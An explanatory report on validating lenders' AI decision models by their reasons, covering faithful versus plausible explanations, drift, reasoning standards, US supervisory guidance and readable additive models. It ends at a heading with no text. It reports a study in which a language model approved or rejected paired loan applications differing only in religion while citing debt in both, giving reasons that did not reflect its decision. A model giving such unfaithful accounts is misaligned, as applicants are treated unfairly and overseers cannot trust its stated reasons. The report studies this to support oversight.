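# Using explanations to check, over time, how an organization's AI models reach their decisions

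## The decision model, its explanation and its reviewers

A decision model is a model that makes or recommends an organization's decisions about individual cases. Lenders use such models to score loan applications, and employers use them to screen candidates. The managers responsible for those decisions usually check a model by its results, such as how many loans defaulted. They can also check its reasons by comparing explanations of what drove its outputs with a reasoning standard, the organization's written statement of which considerations may drive a decision, in which direction and how strongly. Applicants and markets change and developers replace models, so a check made only before launch goes out of date.

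A consumer lender might use two decision models. Its own developers built Model A, which estimates the probability that an applicant will default (fail to repay) from four inputs: income, debt ratio (the share of income that already goes to debt payments), length of employment and postcode. The lender rents Model B, a language model like those behind chatbots, from a vendor. Model B reads the whole loan file, including payslips, bank statements and staff notes, and recommends approving or declining the loan, with reasons. A case reviewer on the lender's staff sees Model A's estimate and Model B's recommendation and makes the decision.

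### How the two models work

Model A is a boosted-tree model. A tree, in this sense, is a short chain of yes-or-no tests on the inputs: whether income is below some amount, say, and then whether the debt ratio is above some percentage. Each path through the tests ends in a number. The developers start from a table of past loans, one row per borrower, holding the four inputs and a last column for whether the borrower defaulted. A training program fits a small tree to that last column, measures where the predictions are off, fits a second tree to the remaining errors, and carries on, often for hundreds of rounds. For a new applicant with inputs x, the model adds up the numbers from all M trees and turns the sum into a probability:

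F(x) = b + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x)))

Here b is a constant and h₁(x) is the number the first tree gives for this applicant. One tree can test income and then postcode, so the effect of income on the score can depend on where the applicant lives, and the model has no single weight for income. Lenders accept that complication because the method predicts well. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, cite a 2022 comparison in which gradient boosting, Model A's family, was generally preferable to deep neural networks on structured credit data.

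A language model learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next fragment of a document. It produces an answer by repeating that prediction, adding each new fragment to the text it uses to predict the next one. The developers can use Model B without a table of the lender's past loans. They write instructions in ordinary language, attach the file and get prose back, sometimes preceded by a chain of thought, which is text the model writes while working towards its answer.

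Nobody chooses Model B's inputs one by one, either. An applicant's religion can reach Model A only through whatever trace it leaves in four columns of a table, but Model B may read a bank statement in the loan file that lists donations to a mosque or a church. Model B also generates its reasons by the same process as its recommendation, so the lender cannot treat them as a log of the computation.

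Systems close to Model B exist. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Austria's Erste Bank. A language model first turns the bank's 90-paragraph corporate lending policy into separate rules, which experts can inspect and correct. It then checks a loan application against each rule and returns a verdict (compliant, non-compliant, policy exception, missing information or manual review) with a justification drawn from the application. In a test of 36 rules on 11 real applications, the prototype correctly marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about and found some that staff had overlooked. It also raised false alarms, and Voboril presents it as an aid to human reviewers. The test did not measure whether the justifications match what produced the verdicts. Some US banks have gone beyond prototypes. American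 Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* describes many of them as deploying autonomous AI agents in loan processing and underwriting.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Regulators have not agreed on what it means to explain a model. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, collects several definitions. US agencies define explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", which concerns the computation. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it by how far people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms, which depends on the people. MIT Sloan's *What is artificial intelligence explainability?* also makes users' trust part of the definition. That is awkward for anyone checking a model, because a reassuring but wrong account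 would meet the definition. It is safer to use the word "explanation" for any account shown to a person of why a model gave a particular output or behaves as it does, and then to judge how good the account is.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the computation that produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

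A lending experiment shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each in paired versions meant to differ in only one attribute. In one pair, the difference was a single sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, approved one version and rejected the other. Neither answer cited religion. Both discussed the same debt ratio, which the model described as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval. A case reviewer who saw only one of the answers would have found a sensible explanation about debt. A single pair could differ by chance, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run. Across all 2,500 applications, though,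 the model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Another language model wrote the paired versions, and some may have differed in more than the intended attribute, although Arcuschin and colleagues screened for this.

A faithful explanation of Model A's decision can also seem wrong to reviewers. Suppose the past loans include some from a town where a factory closed, and many people there lost jobs they had held for twenty years and defaulted. The trees may then add risk for very long employment in that postcode. An explanation that long employment counted against the applicant would be faithful, but most case reviewers would take it for a software fault. Their disbelief is useful if it leads someone to look at the model, but harmful if the developers respond by finding an explanation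 that people like better.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring that explanations are faithful because the people who receive them do better work. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

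Plausibility also varies with the audience. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) ties it to the user's knowledge and biases, so an explanation that satisfies a new case reviewer may not satisfy a veteran. In language models, training is a likely cause of the gap between plausibility and faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training favours explanations that sound right to people.

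Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the model's computation, so for some inputs it will not match what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model and range of cases. Researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly. They rely on indirect tests based on different assumptions, and the conclusions can vary with the task and the model, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats the validation of faithfulness as an open problem.

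Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why Model A gave this applicant a high risk. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all the cases it may meet. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a loan model where income alone explains the decision on one applicant, because other people with the same income would very likely get the same answer whatever their age. Income may still describe the whole model poorly if the outcome for many other applicants depends on how income combines with something else. Analysts often build a global picture by averaging local explanations, as *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes, but averaging can hide a factor's influence. If postcode raises the estimated risk in one district and lowers it by as much in another,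 its plain average effect is near zero, although it matters to nearly every applicant. A manager checking the model's reasons therefore needs global explanations to find patterns across cases and local ones to see what happened to one person.

### Validation, monitoring and two kinds of change

Validation means testing whether a model is fit for its purpose, before first use and during use. Banks have done this formally for years. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, divides validation into three parts. The first is assessing conceptual soundness, meaning whether the design, data and assumptions make sence, and the agencies mention interpretability measures as one practical way to do this. The second is outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. The third is ongoing monitoring,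 which checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients and markets change.

Outcomes analysis for Model A checks whether, for example, about one in ten of the borrowers to whom the model gave a 10% probability of default did default. This is straightforward in principle, but the lender must wait months or years for the outcomes and never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have defaulted. Shoeibi and colleagues add that default on a granted loan is only a stand-in for creditworthiness.

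The guidance covers the lender's Model A but not its Model B. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and they exclude generative AI because it is too new and changing too fast. Even for Model A, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin from the regulator of US national banks, announces a planned request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI. Until rules follow, a lender has to decide for itself how to validate a system like Model B.

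Monitoring has to separate two kinds of change. Let x be the inputs and y the outcome, here whether the borrower defaults. Data drift is a change over time in P(x), the distribution of the inputs that a deployed model receives. If the lender starts advertising to recent graduates, Model A will receive more applications from people with low incomes and short employment. This is data drift even if such people repay as they always did. The second kind, which many researchers call concept drift, is a change in P(y | x), the probability of each outcome for given inputs. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) gives the example of a recession, in which unemployment and defaults rise and a given income or employment status no longer carries the same risk. Attribution drift, a change in how much a model's outputs depend on each input, differs from both because analysts measure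 it on the model's explanations and can do so before any outcome is known.

The right response depends on which change has happened. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes a sequence of checks for a credit model that has become worse at separating good borrowers from bad. The validator first rules out chance, then a changed mix of products or sales channels. Next, the validator reweights the older borrowers so that their inputs resemble those of current borrowers, and recomputes the model's earlier performance. If it drops to today's level, the applicants have become harder to tell apart and the model may be sound. Any remaining gap is a sign that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and that the model may need to be rebuilt. Wang, who validates models at Citigroup, tested the sequence on simulated data.

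Shoeibi and colleagues trained models on loans that the US platform LendingClub made in 2013 and applied them to loans from 2016. Between those years, the default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models still ranked borrowers about as well as before, but the default probabilities they predicted were too low. Shifting every score by the same constant removed most of the error. A lender that checked only the ranking would have missed the problem and underpriced its loans. Shoeibi and colleagues could not identify the cause from the public data. Their checks detected only fairly large artificial changes, so they could have missed a subtler shift in the relation.

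### Who can see and change what

The people around a decision model see different parts of it. At the lender, the division looks like this.

| Role | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Case reviewer | One loan file at a time, with Model A's score, Model B's recommendation and any explanations | The decision on that application |
| Business manager | Approval and default rates, complaints, samples of decisions and explanations | The score at which the lender declines, the permitted uses of each model, the reasoning standard |
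| Independent validator | Model A's data, code and test results; Model B's instructions and outputs, and what the vendor discloses | Nothing in the models directly, but can demand corrections or advise against use |
| Developer | All of Model A; the instructions and software around Model B | Model A's inputs and training; Model B's instructions |
| Vendor | The inner workings of the language model | The language model itself, including its replacement by a new version |

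Validators need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get something changed. The US agencies call critical analysis by such people "effective challenge". Developers can do useful early testing, as Sudjianto and Zhang (2024) note in *Model Validation Practice in Banking* from their experience under the previous US guidance, but independent people should then review that work. The explanation also has to suit the reader's role. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite insurance supervisors who expect auditors to need far more technical detail than policyholders do.

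Vendors are common and make all of this harder. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) takes its figure from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority. A vendor may keep its code, data and methods to itself, but the US agencies still expect a bank to understand and monitor what it bought. In the Erste Bank prototype, information was withheld on both sides, as the hosting company's terms also kept the provider's staff from reviewing the loan applications. Under such an arrangement, nobody can both see the cases and inspect the model's computation.

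Roles and people need not match one to one. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, someone watches many outputs and has the system redesigned or retrained. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. One person may work in several layers. For example, a case reviewer who overrides Model B also contributes to systemic oversight by reporting that the model keeps making the same mistake. Without such reports, the developers may never learn of it. In a hiring system they analyzed, Gaube and colleagues found two formally designated overseers and a risk that each would leave the job to the other. A small lender risks having too few people to keep roles separate. Its business manager can also review cases without much loss, but if its only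 developer also validates Model A, the model has had no independent check.

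## Why check reasons as well as results

A validator who examines Model A's reasons needs the reasoning standard to compare them with. The standard also gives "on track" an exact meaning. A decision model is on track, for a stated period and range of cases, when the standard permits the considerations that drive its outputs and the direction and strength of each one's effect.

The validator works from an explanation of the model, and so must check separately whether the explanation matches the model and whether the model, as explained, meets the standard. If a faithful explanation shows a breach of the standard, the model is off track. If the explanation is unfaithful, the validator can't tell whether the model is off track, and should record the result as "unknown" rather than as a pass or a fail. For example, an explanation that mentions only income and debts would falsely reassure the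 validator about a model that relies on postcode, and one that wrongly cites postcode would lead developers to repair a sound model.

### A standard for the lender

The lender's standard might have five lines.

| Line | Applies to | Can the lender test it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. With everything else equal, a higher debt ratio never lowers the estimated risk. | Model A | Yes, by changing the debt ratio in real applications and recomputing the estimate |
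| 2. With everything else equal, longer employment never raises the estimated risk. | Model A | Yes, in the same way |
| 3. A change of postcode alone moves the estimated probability of default by at most two percentage points. | Model A | Yes, by substituting every postcode the lender serves |
| 4. Religion, and anything that stands in for it, has no effect. | Both models | In part |
| 5. The recommendation takes a fair view of the applicant's circumstances. | Model B | No |

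The developers can test lines 1 to 3 because they can run Model A as often as they like. In a tree model, the estimate changes only where an input crosses a threshold in one of the trees. A program can therefore cover every possible debt ratio for a given applicant by trying one value in each gap between thresholds. Because the test runs the model itself, its results are accurate for the cases tried. Next year's applicants may still have combinations of inputs that nobody tried.

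Line 4 is harder to check. For Model B, the lender can repeat the paired test that Arcuschin and colleagues ran. In Model A, postcode may stand in for religion where members of a religious community live close together, and most lenders keep no record of religion that they could use to measure this. The phrase "anything that stands in for it" is also open-ended, so the lender can test only the stand-ins that someone has thought of.

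A committee would easily approve line 5, but no test could show a breach of it. The lender could replace it with a narrower rule, such as requiring every fact Model B gives as a reason to appear in the loan file. A reviewer can check this on a sample of files, although even a true fact may not be what produced the recommendation.

### Three cases that test the definition

Suppose the developers build a rival to Model A, and the two models approve and decline exactly the same people among last year's 10,000 applicants. Model A relies mostly on the debt ratio, while the rival relies mostly on postcode, which worked just as well because nearly all the heavily indebted applicants lived in three districts. The lender cannot choose between the models on results, because both would have led to the same losses. Yet Model A is on track and the rival breaches line 3. Their decisions will diverge when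 a family without debts moves into one of the three districts and applies for a loan. The lender can detect the rival's reliance on postcode right away by substituting postcodes in old applications.

Now suppose that Model A stays the same but a recession begins, and people with a given income and debt ratio default more often than before. The model still meets every line of the standard, so it is on track, even though its probabilities are now too low and the lender is losing money on it. The definition of "on track" excludes accuracy because otherwise managers could not tell from a failed check whether the reasons or the predictions had gone wrong. They need outcomes analysis as well, to check the predictions.

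The town with the closed factory is a harder case. The trees learned that very long employment there raises the risk of default. Suppose recent defaults in the town confirm this. Model A's reason is then better than the approved one, but line 2 forbids it, so the model is off track for those applicants, in the sense that it departs from what the organization approved. The managers can have the developers constrain the model, or they can write an exception into line 2. They should not write the exception merely because the model departs from the line, since a standard revised that way soon describes whatever the model does. The exception needs grounds from outside the model, such as the town's default records and a judgement about whether the pattern will last once people have found other work. Even good evidence of this kind would not justify an exception to line 4, because the lender excluded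 religion for reasons other than accuracy.

### The argument from late and missing outcomes

Writing a standard and testing models against it costs money, and a lender that already tracks defaults may wonder what it gets in return. The argument for inspecting reasons has four premises:

1. The outcomes that would expose a faulty model arrive late.
2. Refused applicants yield no outcome at all.
3. A model can succeed for a wrong reason until conditions change.
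4. Inspection can reveal the wrong reason before the outcomes do.

If all four are true, a lender that checks only outcomes will miss some faults and find others later than it could have. This does not mean the lender can stop checking outcomes or must scrap every model it cannot explain.

**Late outcomes.** The delay comes partly from waiting for loans to run and partly from needing enough of them. Suppose Model A gives applicants in one district a 10% chance of defaulting within a year, and the true figure is 13%. Even if the model were right, the observed default rate among n loans would vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / n), which is 3 percentage points for 100 loans and 1.5 for 400. The lender therefore needs about 400 loans before a three-point gap amounts to two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a gap seriously. Even then, the observed gap will reach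 the threshold only about half the time. At 40 such loans a month, the lender needs ten months to make them and another year for the last ones to run, so it learns of the fault after nearly two years.

Many outcomes arrive faster than this. A shop whose model sets prices sees the effect on sales within days, so the premise that results come late hardly applies to it. Lenders also get some early signals, because some borrowers miss their first payment. But a borrower who pays for eight months and then defaults gives no early signal, and those may be the borrowers the model gets wrong.

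**Missing outcomes.** If Model A declines nearly everyone from one district, the lender gets almost no evidence about whether people there repay, and retraining the model on the lender's own loans will not correct the mistake. The lender could get some of the missing evidence by approving a small random share of the people it would have refused, or by looking up how refused applicants repaid other lenders. But a lender that refuses 300 people a month and approves 2% of them at random gets only six extra loans a month, spread over all districts, and will lose money on some of them. People who borrowed elsewhere did so on other terms, and those whom every lender refused have no repayment record. Inspecting the model can show that postcode is driving the refusals, so the lender knows where random approvals would be most informative, but it cannot show who would have repaid.

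**Success for a wrong reason.** The rival that relied on postcode is an invented example, but researchers have found real ones, such as a pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk because hospitals had given asthmatic patients extra care. Checking for wrong reasons assumes, however, that people can tell them from right ones. The philosopher Alex London questioned this for medicine in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) sets out his argument that tested accuracy is enough to justify using an AI system where causal knowledge is thin. Medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work (doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked), and people explain their own decisions imperfectly, so London considers it unreasonable to hold AI systems to a higher standard. He also argues that if hospitals prefer a less accurate system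 because they can explain it, patients will suffer missed diagnoses and needless tests.

Much of this also applies to credit. Nobody has a settled theory of why people default, and a manager who believes that long employment always makes a borrower safer is relying on a hunch, as the factory town example shows. But London's argument relies on accuracy tests, which measure a model's performance only under the conditions of the test. His defenders can answer that users should retest often and use the model only for the tasks it was tested for. That answer works well in medicine, where a clinical trial can follow both treated and untreated patients. A lender that retests Model A still faces late and missing outcomes, so tested accuracy is a weaker reason to rely on a model in lending than in a hospital.

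The two sides also agree on more than they appear to. Durán and Jongsma, whose 2021 defence of opaque medical systems Buijsman discusses, hold that people may believe a system's results if it is reliable, but they count expert knowledge towards reliability. Buijsman gives the example of a system that scores criminality from photographs of faces. It might do well in a technical test, but it would still not meet their standard of reliability, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. Experts who reject the system for that reason are already judging which considerations may drive a decision. The two sides still disagree about how much of the model's use of its inputs anyone has to inspect.

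Buijsman's own reply accepts that outcomes are what matter but denies that a model's accuracy is enough to determine them. A person usually makes the decision using the model's advice, and experiments have found that people follow accurate advice too little or too much. Mistakes also need correcting afterwards. A refused loan applicant may accept every fact in the file but dispute what the lender inferred from it, and accuracy figures don't help resolve that dispute. Buijsman admits that explanations from current methods often fall short of these purposes. He also concedes that if an opaque system still produces better final results, there is no objection to it based on outcomes.

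Even if inspecting a model's reasons never caught a fault earlier, there would be other objections to checking only its results. Vredenburgh (2022), whom Buijsman also discusses, argues that people have a right to the information they need to speak up for themselves, both to plan ahead and to have mistakes corrected. An applicant who does not know that the debt ratio decided the outcome cannot tell whether paying off a credit card would help.

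**Earlier detection.** The last premise fails if the explanation leaves out the fault. HealthExec, reporting on a paper by Boris Babic and colleagues, describes a common practice in which people read a simple function that approximates an opaque model's outputs, while the opaque model still makes the decisions. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* answers that even an approximation can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves and make clinicians who work with it more accurate. That may be enough for a clinician but not for a validator, because an approximation can be close for most applicants and still be wrong for the few hundred people in one town. The premise is therefore strongest for tests that run Model A itself, like those for lines 1 to 3, and much weaker for the reasons that Model B writes.

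The models' outputs can show the lender a gap between groups without showing its cause. Krishnan (2020), again in Buijsman's account, objects that the distribution of results across groups is enough to identify bias, without any explanation of the model. Outputs do have an advantage over outcomes, since the lender has them at once and for refused applicants too. But if the approval rate in one district is ten percentage points lower than elsewhere, the cause could be lower incomes or the postcode itself, and line 3 permits only a small effect of postcode. The lender has to find out what the model responds to before it can tell which explanation is right.

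### Human oversight as a substitute

MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* reports that 23 of the 30 academics and practitioners on a 2025 panel (77%) disagreed or strongly disagreed with the statement "Effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability in AI systems." The magazine ran the panel with Boston Consulting Group. The result is relevant here because some managers will think that the models' reasons matter less when a case reviewer makes every decision.

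Most of the panel thought explanation and oversight complement each other. Sameer Gupta of DBS Bank warned that a person who cannot see how a system reached its conclusion becomes a rubber stamp, and Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore thought opacity encourages such rubber-stamping over time. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW said explanations are useful beyond single decisions, because developers need them to debug a system and managers need them to control risk.

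Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management called explainability "a fallacy", arguing that AI systems now rival the human brain in complexity. Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac of the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute agreed with the majority that overseers need to understand a system. But she added that explanation is sometimes impossible, and that strong oversight and expertise in the field must then substitute for it. David Hardoon of Standard Chartered wanted to know what needs explaining, to whom and why before calling for any explanation.

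The panel's vote records opinions on a very general statement, and nobody measured whether overseers catch more errors when they have explanations. Some panellists were also thinking more about whether an explanation sounds plausible than whether it reflects how the model reached its decision. Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq said that people want explanations that "match our gut feel", but a reviewer who gets such an explanation may be more likely to approve a bad recommendation.

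Buijsman describes an arrangement in which oversight does reduce the need for explanation. At a health insurer, an AI system scores incoming claims, and the company pays the high-scoring ones automatically, with regular checks on accuracy. An employee decides all other claims without help from the system, so there is always a person who can explain a rejection. The lender could copy this by letting Model A approve clearly safe applicants and sending the rest to a reviewer who never sees the score. Refused applicants would then get real reasons. The lender would still have to check Model A's reasons, because postcode might decide who gets quick approval and who faces a full review, and the lender would still discover mistaken approvals only later, when borrowers defaulted.

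### The US guidance of April 2026

US bank supervisors ask for checks on both a model's design and its results, but they write little about explanations. Their revised guidance, SR 26-2, replaced a 2011 text, as the Federal Reserve notes in its cover letter. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* applies to each of the three cases above. Validators assessing conceptual soundness could catch the rival model that relies on postcode, because they can examine its design without waiting for loans to fail. The agencies suggest interpretability measures, or a comparison with other models, where these are more practical than a review of the underlying theory. That suits Model A, whose trees contain no theory of default to review. This suggestion is the document's only mention of interpretability,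 and the agencies do not recommend a method or ask banks to show that an explanation is faithful.

Outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring would deal with the recession. The bank sets its own performance thresholds, and if the model's performance persistently falls outside them, the bank may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies add that outcomes analysis helps to evaluate expert judgement where a model's design depends on it. It can help to evaluate a reasoning standard too, because the standard is mostly expert judgement. In the factory town, the defaults showed that line 2 was wrong. Effective challenge would then be needed to get the line or the model changed.

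The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticize a bank for not following it. They may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The exclusion of generative and agentic AI (agentic systems take actions as well as produce text) from the guidance drew complaints. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* describes bankers as left to sort out many AI concerns themselves. An opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the exclusion does not necessarily exempt these systems from governance. The guidance supports that reading, because the agencies also write in the footnote excluding these systems that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside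 the scope.

Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that listed "lack of explainability" and unsettled validation methods among the challenges of advanced AI. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. The framework covers credit decisions and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, so examiners could use it to review Model B if the lender were a national bank.

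According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one factor in classifying how risky a use is, alongside the consequences of a decision and how easily the bank can reverse it. Banks may adapt principles from model risk management to systems whose answers vary from run to run and that vendors keep updating. The framework creates no enforceable requirements, so a lender still has to set its own reasoning standard.

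## Models that can be read directly

If the lender uses a model simple enough for people to read, the model is its own explanation. The validator then only has to compare the model with the reasoning standard, without checking whether a separate explanation is faithful.

### Scorecards and additive models

The simplest such model is the scorecard, which assigns points to each range of an input. A lender's scorecard might give 0 points for a debt ratio below 20%, 15 points for one between 20% and 40%, and 40 points for anything higher. The lender adds up the points and declines applicants who score above a cut-off. The whole model fits on a sheet of paper, but the ranges are crude. Applicants with debt ratios of 39% and 41% get very different points, while those with 21% and 39% get the same.

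*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the AUC of a model predicting pneumonia deaths fell by about 0.01 when it used ranges chosen by doctors instead of exact ages and test results. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who had the outcome than to a random person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An additive model has a curve for each input instead of ranges:

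log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of default. Model A's trees add up to a number on the same scale. But in the additive model, f₁ depends only on income and f₂ only on the debt ratio, so anyone can plot the curves and see the whole model. If every curve is a straight line, the model is a logistic regression.

The explaining technique closest to Model A is the explainable boosting machine, which *InterpretML* (2019) introduced as part of a software package. It uses boosted trees with one restriction: each tree may test only one input. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the fitting:

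1. The program sorts the values of each input into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of past borrowers.
2. It fits a shallow tree to income alone and adds a small fraction of the result to the income curve.
3. It fits the next tree to the errors that remain, using the debt ratio alone, and continues through the other inputs.
4. It returns to income and repeats the cycle many times.
5. It adds up all the trees for each input, which gives one curve per input.

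Because each step is small, the order of the inputs hardly matters. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 random resamples of their data and used the spread between the resulting curves as error bars. They also shifted every curve so that its average over the training data was zero. A score above zero then means above-average risk, and developers can delete a curve without biasing the model's average prediction.

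A sum of single-input curves cannot represent a risk that rises with long employment only in the postcode of the town with the closed factory. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs, such as f(employment, postcode), and plot it as a heat map. The town would appear as an odd patch that a manager could ask about.

### One applicant

Suppose the lender builds an additive version of Model A, and someone applies who has a low income, few debts and a new job.

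| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.0 |
| Income | +1.2 |
| Debt ratio | −0.7 |
| Length of employment | +0.3 |
| Postcode | 0.0 |
| Total log-odds | −0.2 |

The probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^0.2) = 0.45. If the applicant's income had scored zero, the total would be −1.4 and the probability 0.20, so the low income raises the probability from 20% to 45%. For a very safe applicant whose other terms added up to −4, the same +1.2 would raise it only from 2% to 6%. The scores are fixed, but their effect in percentage points depends on the total of the applicant's other terms.

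These contributions are the actual steps of the calculation. For the original Model A, the developers would have to work out contributions afterwards, for example with Shapley values, which divide an output among the inputs.

### Checking curves against the standard

A manager can check lines 1 and 2 of the standard by looking at two plots. The debt-ratio curve must never fall as debts rise, and the employment curve must never rise with length of employment. When the developers tested Model A by changing its inputs, the result applied only to the applicants they tested. In an additive model without pair terms, each curve is the same for every applicant, so the check also applies to next year's applicants.

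Line 3 limits the effect of postcode to two percentage points. A change in log-odds affects the probability most when the probability is near 0.5, where a difference of 0.08 in log-odds moves it by two points. The manager therefore only has to subtract the lowest postcode score from the highest and check whether the result exceeds 0.08. Scores from any pair terms that include postcode also count. The curves help less with line 4 because they cannot show whether postcode is a proxy for religion.

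Some odd shapes in the curves come from a lack of data. Caruana and colleagues found that the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia dropped after age 100, which they attributed to the small number of patients over 95. A plot should therefore show how many past borrowers each part of a curve is based on.

Caruana (2022) later fixed the drop with a direction constraint, which forces an input to act in one direction only. For example, when a tree splits the debt ratio at 40%, the fitting program compares the scores on the two sides and rejects the split if the higher ratios get the lower risk. The resulting curves never fall, so their sum never falls. Boosted-tree software can impose the same constraint on the original Model A, with extra limits on later splits, so the lender can guarantee lines 1 and 2 without being able to read the model.

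A constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its strength. It can also hide a problem in the data, so the developers should first fit the model without the constraint and look at the curves.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

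The researchers also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, written for AAAS, the US scientific society, Caruana recalls that this model produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors the team consulted considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern in the data was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed that treatment.

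The team assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowered risk. They knew ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients, despite its lower accuracy. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it.

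Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on records of 14,199 patients from the project. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The asthma pattern appeared again, and Caruana and colleagues showed that an expert could delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Researchers on the earlier project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that both had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

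Accuracy tests on past patients would not have exposed the fault, because the asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care. A lender's data could contain the same kind of pattern if staff had followed up closely with heavily indebted borrowers and kept them paying. The debt-ratio curve would then fall at its upper end. With a direction constraint from the start, the curve would go flat there instead. It would still understate the risk, but nobody would have a reason to investigate.

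### Correlated inputs and retraining

People with long employment tend to have higher incomes, so the two inputs carry some of the same information, and a fitting program can assign it to either curve with almost no change in the predictions. Explainable boosting machines reduce this problem by fitting the inputs in turn, which tends to divide the shared information between their curves, but Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can still change the other curves. They also warn against reading the curves as causes. A steep employment curve does not show that staying longer in a job would make someone repay.

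This matters when the lender retrains the model and a manager compares the new curves with the old ones. If the income curve has become flatter and the employment curve steeper, the model may have shifted weight from income to employment while its predictions for nearly all applicants stayed the same. The manager can check by running last year's applications through both versions. If few probabilities change, the business effect is small, but each curve must still meet the standard's requirement for it.

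Centring the curves can also mislead. If the new training data contain more people with low incomes, the whole income curve moves down to keep its average at zero, and the baseline or other terms change to compensate. The manager should therefore compare differences within a curve, such as the gap between a low and a middle income, and check whether any change is larger than the error bars.

Deleting a forbidden input and retraining has a similar weakness. Without postcode, the model may recover some of the same pattern from income and employment. The model would meet the postcode line, but the lender would still need to test for inputs that stand in for postcode under line 4.

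### Models with too many terms

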